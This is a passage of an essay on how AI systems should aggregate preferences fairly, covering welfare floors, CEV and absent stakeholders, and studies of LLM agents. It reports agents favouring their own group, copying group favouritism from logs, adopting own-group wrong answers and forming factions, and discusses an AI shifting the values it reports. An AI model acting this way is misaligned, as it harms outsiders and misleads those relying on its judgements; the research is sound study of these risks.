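In the earlier example, favouritism makes X win by 4,072 to 4,000. Suppose the system makes this kind of decision many times, and nobody's own average welfare may fall below 2.5. It can then choose X at most half the time. The 40 outsiders each lose 3 units under X, so adding 0.6 to the weight on each outsider's welfare cancels X's lead of 72 (40 × 0.6 × 3) and makes X and Y tie. The 2.5 floor then determines how often the system chooses each policy.

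Everything depends on where the floor is:

| Nobody's average welfare may fall below | How often the system can choose X |
|---|---|
| 4 | Never |
| 2.5 | At most half the time |
| What they would get from a coin flip between X and Y | Exactly half the time |
| What they get now, if X is already in force | Always |

The coin-flip floor corresponds to one that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest, where nobody is worse off than if the system chose at random. It protects A's members as well as outsiders, so it rules out Y as a permanent policy. This leaves no room for compromise if the system makes only one kind of decision, but a system that makes many different decisions can compensate people for losses on one issue with gains on another. A status quo floor would be worse for B and C, for the same reason as in Nash bargaining.

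The study tested floors on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Maximising total utility without a floor left some people worse off than random answers would have, as did a model of ordinary RLHF. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average utility declined as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of this decline, because satisfying them moved the system away from what most others wanted.

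These tests do not show that a floor would protect outsiders from a parochial majority, because they measured how well the system's choices matched each person's preferences, which could include wishes about other people. In the earlier example with only six hostile members of A, each of the six scores 3 under X and −4 under Y. If nobody's average score may fall below zero, the system must choose X at least 57 per cent of the time. The floor then protects six people from low scores caused by their own resentment, and leaves 40 others worse off. Like maximin, a floor protects outsiders reliably only if it applies to people's own welfare.

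The method could also limit how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a limit reduces the relative weight of people whose preferences require large sacrifices from others. This might restrain a hostile faction, but it could also harm a small group with unusual needs, so it is a poor substitute for a floor.

The constraints in AI companies' published principles would not clearly settle the choice between X and Y. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits a few extreme acts, such as helping people build mass-casualty weapons, but leaves the model to judge most other cases of harm to third parties. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but does not have to represent that side's interests. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should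 not discriminate on the basis of protected traits. This could rule out X if A were an ethnic group and X explicitly favoured its members, but it does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of welfare.

### Is impartiality just another value?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should not build in some values over others simply because of their own moral beliefs. Equal treatment is one such value. Many people think they should favour their family, religion or country, and some philosophical traditions agree. A developer who overrides their votes for the sake of equality seems to impose one side's morality on the other.

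Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors and weights give power to whoever sets them, but reply that ordinary training already distributes power and harm. In their model, RLHF gives the same average results as picking a random rater to decide each question. If A's members make up 80 per cent of the raters instead of 60 and answer without error, the system chooses X 80 per cent of the time. The company that recruits the raters has therefore set each group's weight, even if it never considered this a moral choice.

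This is a good reply to anyone who thinks counting votes is neutral, because someone has to decide who votes, on which options and under which rule. But it doesn't show that equal treatment is the right choice, because if no rule is neutral, a rule that favours A isn't neutral either. Impartiality needs a different argument, such as one based on the system's duty to everyone it serves.

Self-interest can also support equal treatment. No nation makes up a fifth of the world's population, so people of every nationality have a reason to want a global chatbot to protect minorities. This reason is much weaker in the two-policy society, where A always has a majority. A's members would be giving up an advantage, and some may never accept equal treatment.

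Legitimacy also depends on who imposes equal treatment. The German rule came from a public commission of philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and others, and parliament later put part of it into law. Kriebitz and colleagues argue that the public sector should settle the remaining questions instead of leaving them to companies. When a constraint is public and precise, people can see what they lose under it and challenge it, which is much harder when the weights are hidden in a company's choice of raters. Public decisions can still be unfair to outsiders, since a parliament can represent a parochial majority.

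### When a group has a fair claim to more

Equal treatment can be unfair if a group has a good reason to receive more. Suppose A's members get 5 units under X because they built and paid for an irrigation system without help from B and C. The expected-welfare calculation still favours Y, because the table records only what people get, not what they contributed. Imposing Y would take one unit from each member of A without considering whether they were entitled to it.

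A ban on group distinctions can also hurt a minority. Suppose a school that teaches in C's language would raise the welfare of each of C's ten members by 3 units and lower that of each of the other 90 people by 0.2. Total welfare would rise by 12 units, but a strict ban could stop the city from reserving the school's places for C. A ban that applied only to life-and-death decisions, like the German rule, would not prevent the city from doing this.

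Rawls's theory avoids some of these conflicts by leaving room for partiality in private life, which a filter on shared decisions can also do. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that Rawls wanted institutions to give everyone a fair share of resources and opportunities, which people could then use to pursue their own idea of a good life. But this principle does not determine whether the irrigation system should count as part of A's share or as something for everyone.

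A floor can partly accommodate such claims. If the system chooses X half the time, A's members average 4.5 units and everyone else averages 2.5. A's members keep half of their extra unit, and the total is 370, compared with 340 under X and 400 under Y. This compromise is reasonable if A's claim is genuine but not strong enough to justify leaving everyone else with 1 unit. If A has no claim beyond being the majority, Y is the better choice, because the floor gives A's members an advantage while lowering society's total by 30 units.

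## Would outsiders without a vote be safe if people reflected more?

Floors and vetoes protect only those a system counts, and many of those it affects have no say in it. A survey of one country's residents leaves out people in other countries. No survey can reach animals, people who haven't been born yet, or any digital minds (computer programs that can feel) that may one day be created.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. Passengers in a hurry will teach it to drive fast, although driving more slowly would save energy and pollute less. In one study he cites, energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on the car's programming. Only the passengers have standing, so the effect of pollution on everyone else counts only if the passengers care about it.

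Suppose a developer polls the 90 people in groups A and B but not the 10 in C. The effective weight of each C member is the sum of the concern weights that those 90 people give that member. If the 90 care only about their own groups, that sum is zero.

C may still be safe if someone with a vote wants the same policy. Policy Y beats policy X by 360 to 330 even when C's welfare counts for nothing, because X hurts B as well. The danger comes from policies that hurt only C. Suppose policy Z gives everyone in A and B 4.1 units and everyone in C nothing. Compared with Y, the 90 people in A and B gain 9 units in total and C loses 40. If the system ignores C, Z wins by 369 to 360.

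Even a very small amount of concern for C would prevent this. If the 90 people give each C member an average weight of just over 0.0025, C's loss outweighs their gain. If they care about C's average welfare instead of each member's, the weight has to be above 0.025, which is still small.

If the system adds up utilities, only a few people need to care about C. Nine people who each give every C member a weight of 0.03 are enough to make Y win, even if the other 81 do not care about C at all. But in a majority vote, Z would win by 81 to 9. The hope is that enough people would care if they knew more and thought harder.

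### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), introduced in the discussion of delegates, is the most ambitious form of this hope. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Under CEV, an AI would correct mistakes like this and also work out what everyone would want if they were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

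In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so the AI would not treat it as what he really wants. This protects Steve because Fred already has a value that condemns his hatred. Someone who believes on principle that their own group should come first may have no such value.

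Yudkowsky expects moral views to keep improving. He points out that many people still remember racially segregated buses in America, and suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages might one day seem like a crime too.

Agreement under CEV depends on more than the number of people on each side. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Under rules like these, the nine people who care about C might be able to block Z. But later in the same essay he doubts whether such rules should be built in from the start, because they could make the system too hard to improve.

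Yudkowsky has since become more doubtful about trying CEV at all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online explanation of the idea, says that it is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. In a note added in 2023, he writes that it probably was not a good thing for humans to attempt at their present level of intelligence. CEV is still a useful test case, because if outsiders would not be safe even after ideal reflection, ordinary reflection cannot guarantee their safety either.

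### Why start with living humans?

CEV extrapolates the wishes of every living human and nobody else. One of Arbital's main reasons for leaving out animals is that people could be wrong to think animals matter, and including them would make that mistake permanent. If people are right, their own extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Another reason is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be alarming. For example, animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.

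The last reason is political. People who feel left out may fight over the AI or withdraw their support, but animals can do neither. "Everyone alive" is also a simple rule that people could agree on without a long argument about whom to include.

Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally justify consulting only the people who build the AI. The builders could be wrong that everyone else deserves a say, and everyone else's wishes might turn out to be horrifying. So the case for stopping at living humans rests mainly on the political reason, which concerns power rather than moral importance.

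Yet CEV also includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no power over it. Arbital's reasons are that ignoring them would be unkind, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the rule for whom to include simple. The first two reasons also apply to many animals.

"Everyone alive, equally" is also probably not the only natural place to draw the line. A comment on Arbital's page lists several alternatives, including weighting people by their present influence, counting everyone who has ever lived, and counting future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights are an odd choice for anyone trying to avoid conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators.

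The designers have to decide who gets a say at the start because, as Baum points out, a system has to know whom to ask before it can ask them who else should have a say. In the United States, men first had to vote to give women the vote, which shows that people with a vote sometimes share it, but that those without one have to wait until they do. Yudkowsky similarly accepts that a majority of humans could later decide to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

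### Can outsiders rely on the people who care about them?

Defenders of CEV reply that anyone who cares about outsiders will bring that concern into the process. Arbital argues that vegans do not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. In a world with superintelligent AI, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

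This depends on the majority having little at stake. The nine people who care about C can stop Z with weights of 0.03 because Z gives everyone else only 0.1 units. If Z gave everyone in A and B one extra unit, the nine would need weights above 0.25. Protecting C may also leave them less influence to use for themselves. Arbital considers that fair. But it means generous people give up influence to protect outsiders while indifferent people give up nothing, as B's members did when everyone had a fixed budget of concern.

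Some absent people have better advocates than others. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but most children have parents who invest heavily in them. People who will live centuries from now have no such advocates, and research finds that people tend to value future events and future generations less than the present. The Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so most of the people a powerful AI affects could lack advocates like these.

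Yudkowsky himself worries that only 20 per cent of people might care about being good to others, even after reflection. The other 80 per cent might then pass a rule that lets people do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating and torturing digital minds, because the rule would not harm anyone with a vote.

He calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to rule it out in advance, because designers who fixed the outcome would be imposing their own values on humanity. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the result and switch the AI off but could not change anything.

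Arbital later suggests a more elaborate check. The AI would first work out what everyone would want, then check whether the people who contributed to the project, after the same kind of reflection, would find the result too horrible to allow. If they would, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of anyone's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's welfare. If the contributors would still object, the AI would shut down.

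The second attempt is a form of preference filtering that removes indifference as well as malice. It happens only if the contributors object, so digital minds would still depend on the concern of people with a vote, and far fewer people would have a vote this time.

### Counting other beings directly

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret asks readers to imagine a version of CEV that consults only the chief executive of the company that built the AI, or only men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might care about everyone equally, but most people would still reject the plan because that might not happen.

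Moret argues that CEV puts animals and digital minds in the same position, with even more at risk. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for taste. Digital minds might be cheap to copy in vast numbers, and it could be hard to tell whether they were suffering.

His alternative, sentientist CEV, would work out what every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience would want. It would add future beings once they existed. Moret rejects the simpler rule of satisfying everyone who would exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create beings that are easy to please. In the two-policy example, it could create 100 digital minds that each get one unit of satisfaction from X and nothing from Y, and X would beat Y by 440 to 400.

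Under the rule Moret prefers, those who already exist decide whether to create new beings. He expects them to choose carefully because they know that any new beings will have a say. But beings who do not exist yet cannot object to being created in terrible conditions. Once they exist, they can only rely on the AI to improve those conditions.

Including animals also revives Arbital's worry about strange preferences, such as a predator's wish to hunt. Moret replies that the prey would have a say too, and that few desires are as strong as the desire to escape intense suffering. This is a reasonable answer if the system adds up strength of feeling, but a weaker one if it looks for agreement.

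However, animals can have standing without anything like a vote. A system could treat a hen's pain as bad without predicting what the hen would want if she understood the world. That avoids the problem of strange preferences, although somebody would still have to decide how a hen's welfare compares with a person's.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try sentientist CEV in practice. A system that values digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge how much they suffer, while a system that ignored them might never create so many. People who want a human-only version might also react against the attempt and leave animals worse off than before. These risks are reasons to be careful about how to include other beings, but they do not make it safer to rely on human concern for them.

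### Is parochialism a mistake?

Reflection should help most if people are parochial by mistake. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron argues that mistakes partly explain parochialism. He describes an experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef with two groups of three players, who each had 5 Israeli shekels. If a player gave up the money, each member of their group, including that player, received 3 shekels. In one version, each member of the other group also lost 3 shekels.

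| Effect of giving up 5 shekels | The player | Player's group in total | Other group in total | Everyone | Rate of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other group unaffected | −2 | +4 | 0 | +4 | 27% |
| Other group harmed | −2 | +4 | −9 | −5 | 55% |

Players were twice as likely to make the sacrifice when it hurt outsiders and left the six players worse off overall. Baron suggests that two illusions contribute to this behaviour. People think that if they contribute, others like them will too. They also feel that a gift to their own group comes back to them, without working out that they get back only 3 of the 5 shekels.

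A player who did the sum might keep the money, which would spare the other group. But correcting this mistake appeals to the player's self-interest without creating any concern for outsiders. It would not help C, because the members of A and B really gain from Z.

In another of Baron's experiments, people chose how their own country and another should share the cost of a common project, such as reinforcing a peacekeeping force. Between 4 and 12 per cent chose the option that favoured their own country even when told that almost everyone had voted for a different option. The figure was highest when their country had already contributed more than the other and an international agency was making the decision.

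Baron also tried approval voting, which lets people support several options instead of one. He hoped people would then vote both as citizens of their country and as members of a larger group. Approval voting generally increased support for the most efficient option. It also reduced the number of people who would impose the option that favoured their own country, but Baron reports this only for participants whose other answers had already changed under approval voting, so it may not hold for everyone else.

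People's sense of fairness can also depend on who a question includes in the group. In a study by Ubel, Baron and Asch, many people would rather give every patient a test that prevented 1,000 cancers than give half of them a test that prevented 1,100. Some changed their minds when they learned that the same insurer covered a second state where the test was not available, so it could not reach everyone anyway. Mentioning people outside the original group made these participants care more about efficiency, but not more about the people in the second state.

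These experiments suggest that people would abandon some parochial choices if they were asked a clearer question or did a simple calculation. They do not suggest that people would abandon most of them, since many believe they ought to favour those close to them and would probably still defend this after thinking about it.

### Discussion and contact

Discussion can make people more parochial, as it did in an experiment by Schwartz-Shea and Simmons that Baron cites. The effect may depend on who takes part and how the discussion is run. In *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2017) had Finnish citizens discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups, and reported an increase in empathy for immigrants. But people can feel more empathy for immigrants without being willing to give anything up for them.

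AI can also help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on thousands of people in the United Kingdom. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Participants then criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

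The system looks for statements that the participants will endorse, and that goal doesn't require it to consider anyone else. If A and B used it to discuss Z without C, they could come to agree on Z more strongly than before.

Field experiments with random assignment have tested contact between hostile groups more directly. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) added Muslim players to some Christian amateur football teams and extra Christian players to others. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims did not consistently improve.

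In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), Scacco and Warren placed young Christian and Muslim men in the Nigerian city of Kaduna in either mixed or single-religion computer classes. After 16 weeks, the mixed classes had not reduced prejudice. Their students discriminated less than those in single-religion classes, but mainly because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination.

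The kind of contact matters too. In *Types of Contact*, Lowe (2021) assigned young men from different castes in India to cricket teams. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and showed less favouritism, while playing against other castes generally did not help and sometimes did harm.

Contact can therefore change how people behave, sometimes for months and toward people they have not met, but the effects may not reach far beyond the setting where the contact took place. This limits how much contact can help those without a vote, because most people will never meet the foreigners their choices affect, and nobody alive today can meet someone who will be born in 200 years.

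### Representatives for the absent

A developer could appoint someone to speak for outsiders without a vote, instead of waiting for people to care about them. Foreigners need this least because the developer can ask them what they want, whereas future people, animals and perhaps digital minds cannot answer for themselves.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in a laboratory game in which one group's choices affected later groups. When some participants negotiated on behalf of future generations, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent otherwise. This is a large effect for a small change, though the game's stakes were modest.

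Real representatives usually depend on the people they are meant to restrain. Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006 and did not appoint a successor.

The outcome can depend on who represents C. If C's welfare counts as much as everyone else's, Y beats Z by 400 to 369. But suppose A and B choose C's representative, who reports that each C member would lose only 0.5 units under Z instead of 4. C's total loss then appears to be 5, less than the 9 units that A and B gain, so Z wins even though C is formally represented.

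Nobody can check a representative's report of what future people want against what those people would have said. The representative could be someone with no stake in the decision, or different groups could each choose their own. A fixed rule, such as a limit on how much the system may harm future people, would leave less to the representative's judgement, but somebody would still have to set the limit.

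### Reporting values or changing them

An AI system that talks to millions of people could try to make them care more about outsiders, but it would then be changing the values it is supposed to report. If it raised the average weight that A and B give each C member from 0.002 to 0.003, the winner would switch from Z to Y, and lowering the weight again would switch it back. In both cases, the system could truthfully say that it was following people's values.

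Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines "manipulation" as any action that shifts society's combined values toward what the person acting wants. His extreme example is someone who kills everyone who disagrees with them, so that an AI measuring society's values would find only people who share the killer's. But the definition also covers teaching ethics, which Baum thinks is usually good.

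Designers therefore need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable. Baum argues that they cannot get it from society's combined values, because the influence has changed those values. If a chatbot persuades most people that chatbots should persuade people, their agreement does not show that the persuasion was acceptable.

CEV is meant to avoid this by having the AI predict what people would conclude, without trying to change their minds. Moret stresses that the AI would apply the improvements to models of people, not to the people themselves. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. But this makes the AI's predictions very hard to check. If it predicted that A's members would care about C after enough reflection, they could not tell whether it had discovered something about them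 or whether the result came from how the designers had defined reflection.

The risk of open persuasion is that it changes real people's views, though they can hear the arguments and reject them. A developer could make it safer by recording people's views beforehand, showing them the strongest arguments on each side, and publishing how much their answers changed.

A developer who has already decided that C should be protected does not need to persuade anyone first. Giving C's welfare a weight of 1 has the same effect on the choice between Y and Z, and it makes clear who made the decision.

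## Do AI agents bring group favouritism of their own?

Giving C's welfare a weight of 1 protects C only if the system applies that weight. Developers may use AI agents to score policies for everyone or to bargain on behalf of A, B and C. In the two-policy example, an agent adding up welfare would score X above Y only if it counted each member of A more than twice as much as anyone else. Many real choices are closer than that, so a smaller bias could decide them.

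### Sentences and assigned identities

The early evidence came from text that models generated. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) gave 77 large language models (LLMs) sentences to complete, with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, favoured the in-group and disparaged the out-group, as did some of the models with further training. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, the models included GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

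In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern. When they gave a model a social identity in its prompt, it favoured the group with that identity and showed bias against others.

A model that praises "we" when completing a sentence may only be reproducing how people write, and its answer takes nothing away from anyone. More recent studies have therefore asked agents to divide something or make a decision.

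### A label, with and without a cost

The most detailed of these studies, *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log showed each agent what it had given and received, from whom, and which group everyone belonged to.

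Each agent then made a series of decisions, with no memory of the previous ones. Chen matched these decisions so that they differed in only one respect. Chen measured the effect of the label by showing or hiding the group labels when the agent had no log, and the effect of history by adding the log when the labels were visible. The favouritism score is the insider's points minus the outsider's, so an even split scores 0 and giving everything to the insider scores 10.

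There were two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the costly version, it could keep some. Chen ran both on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
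| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a clear label effect in the free version, with a median of about 6 points. When agents could keep points, the median fell to about 2 and history became the main cause of favouritism, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. History could add little in the free version because agents already gave most of the points to insiders based on the label alone. On most models, the history effect also extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never dealt with the agent.

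Some of the history effect may come from agents giving away more points when they have a log. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a log, they kept at most 2.8 on all but two models. An agent that gives away four points and splits them 3 to 1 scores 2. If it gives away eight points in the same proportion, it scores 4, although it is no more biased.

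It is also unclear whether agents responded to losing points, since the points have no use outside the game. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, even though agents still had no points to lose. Letting agents keep points reduced the share to zero.

### Copying the group

To find out what agents learned from the log, Chen replaced it with invented logs. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent now had to consider had been stingy toward the agent, and the outsider had been generous. The table gives favouritism scores in the costly version, with labels hidden.

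| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

An even-handed history removed most or all of the bias on every model, and a history of favouring outsiders reversed it. Generosity cannot explain the reversal, because it can widen a gap between insiders and outsiders but not reverse one. A model that had simply learned from psychology papers that people favour their own group would not start favouring the other group either. Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do.

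An individual's past behaviour could outweigh this favouritism. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost exactly evenly between insiders and outsiders after real games, but Astra and Sonnet favoured insiders by more than 5.5 points after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. Astra's score was 5.0 when the log contained only other agents' choices, and 0.2 when it contained only its own past choices. In the real games, every copy of Astra had begun with an even split, so there was no favouritism to copy. Opus largely resisted copying the groups' self-favouritism, though it did follow a group that favoured outsiders.

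Hiding group labels doesn't always prevent favouritism. Agents that had read a log with group labels kept favouring insiders after the labels disappeared, because they still recognised the names. When Chen gave the same candidates new names, this favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The result fits *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026), which ran 500-turn simulations with six families of models. Agents trusted their own group more when they could see group labels, but not when Lee hid them.

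Information about need also affected favouritism, as it seemed to in the two Colombian communities. In a version with rich and poor groups, GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism was 6.7 points when agents could not see one another's wealth and 4.0 points when they could. Agents in poor groups favoured their own members more than agents in rich groups did.

### Humans as the other group

Agents might also divide the world into AI systems and people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients. Option 7 treated both equally, and lower-numbered options favoured the recipient from the agent's own group.

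When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was between 2.8 and 4.7, depending on how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. In the harshest version, most steps toward the insider gave the insider 2 points and took 4 from the outsider. Under the concern-weight formula, such a step makes sense only if γ is less than half of α. The average choice in this version was still 4.7, so at least some agents took such steps.

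The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human. The average choice returned to about 7, the same as when both recipients belonged to one group. Some bias came back when the researchers planted false claims that the recipients were not human. A check that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' stored records removed this bias.

GPT-4o mini is an old model. The agents also gave up nothing by favouring insiders, and label effects in Chen's study were largest under that condition. The agents were told that their own final outcome would depend on how others treated them, so they may have favoured insiders because they expected favourable treatment in return, rather than because they preferred insiders. Many experiments with people have the same ambiguity.

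### Whose answers agents accept

An agent can treat groups unequally even when it isn't dividing anything between them, by believing some groups more readily than others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) questions with one correct answer. Seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often the model switched from its own answer to theirs.

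| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Participants with the model's own colour label | 16.4% |
| Participants with the other colour label | 4.2% |

Models followed other AI systems more than unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less than unlabelled participants, but this difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that training rewards models for deferring to people. Models may also have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, which would make the human and unlabelled conditions nearly the same.

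Models were more likely to follow their own group's wrong majority when a single member of the other group gave the correct answer. The rate rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent, averaged over the different kinds of group. If agents for A, B and C discussed a policy and only C's agent noticed a mistake, its objection might strengthen the others' agreement.

Most of these effects became small and statistically insignificant when the researchers asked models to reason step by step before answering. Models then adopted 8.1 per cent of wrong answers from their own group and 5.6 per cent of those from another group, and the presence of a correct outsider no longer made the results worse.

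Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found larger effects with agents that play characters. They gave each agent a short description of a person, then showed it conflicting answers from a peer with a similar description and a peer with a different one. On a test of academic knowledge, these were GPT-4o's results when one peer was right and the other wrong:

| Difference between the two peers' similarity to the agent | Correct when the similar peer was right | Correct when the dissimilar peer was right |
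|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Largest | 87.0% | 58.0% |

Hiding the peers' descriptions largely removed the bias. Telling agents to judge answers only on the facts also reduced it, and worked better than two elaborate reasoning procedures. GPT-4o was most biased on the subjects where it was least accurate on its own, which is also where help from outsiders would be most useful.

Part of this bias may be role-play. An agent told to act as a particular kind of person could reasonably infer that this person trusts people like themselves. The bias could still do harm in an agent that represents a group, because a description of that group could have the same effect.

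### Visible labels and cooperation

Group labels can also make agents worse at tasks in which they share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed teams of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In one game, the team had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In another, the agents voted to remove one another. The agents succeeded or failed as a team, and none gained from having a leader from its own model family.

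The team split into factions by family in all 12 set-ups when agents could see which family each of them belonged to, and in none when they couldn't. Showing these family labels reduced the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent on average, and teams needed about 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more text to reach a decision. In a team of nine agents from three equally large families, a leader needs seven votes, which requires support from all three families.

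The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models, or replaced them with colours. The split therefore did not depend on agents recognising their own kind. It also does not show that they disliked the others, because they had almost no other basis for choosing a leader and a shared label is easy to agree on. But factions also formed when the leader had to answer a difficult science question for the team, which gave the agents a better reason to prefer one candidate to another. Labelled teams were about 10 per cent less likely to answer correctly.

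Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding these labels from the agents while letting the software that manages the agents record them. This suits a team of agents working on one task, but it would be much harder in a negotiation between groups, because each delegate has to know which group it represents.

Testing agents one at a time could miss divisions that form when they interact. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 simple learning agents that trusted others more when their views agreed. Biased agents treated messages from their own group as closer to their own views than they were, and messages from the other group as further away. Even without bias, the agents split into two camps, but these were unrelated to the group labels. Whether the camps matched the labels depended on how strong the bias was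 and how many agents had it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between language models can create, magnify or overturn a bias, depending on the number of agents.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ most on how much a group label alone matters. Stakes explain part of the difference. The label effect in Chen's study shrank when agents could keep points, whereas agents in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Del Giudice and colleagues gave up nothing by favouring insiders.

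The wording of the task also affects the results. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. The nine stronger models kept a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings, so the conclusion that agents copy their group is much better supported for those models than for the smaller ones.

Newer models are not always less biased. In the free version, the label effect was 2.72 points for GPT-4o mini, 9.57 for the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra, and zero for the later GPT-6 Astra. None of the other experiments tested the three models that split points evenly, so those models might avoid forming factions, or they might join in once other agents had started. Fifteen of Chen's 18 models came from one company, and the most capable Claude model was not among them.

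Step-by-step reasoning does not always remove group favouritism either. It removed most of the group effects in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, but o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, still had history effects of 7.21 and 5.68 points in Chen's costly version. This is probably because a model can reason its way to the correct answer to a factual question, whereas Chen's task doesn't specify how to divide the points.

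### Agents that represent people

These results suggest that when an agent acts for human groups, how it sees a group behave may matter more than the group's name. Suppose a city asks an agent to score policies X and Y and gives it the city's past decisions, most of which favoured A. The scores might still be biased after a designer removes every mention of A, if the agent can recognise the favoured districts or families in the record.

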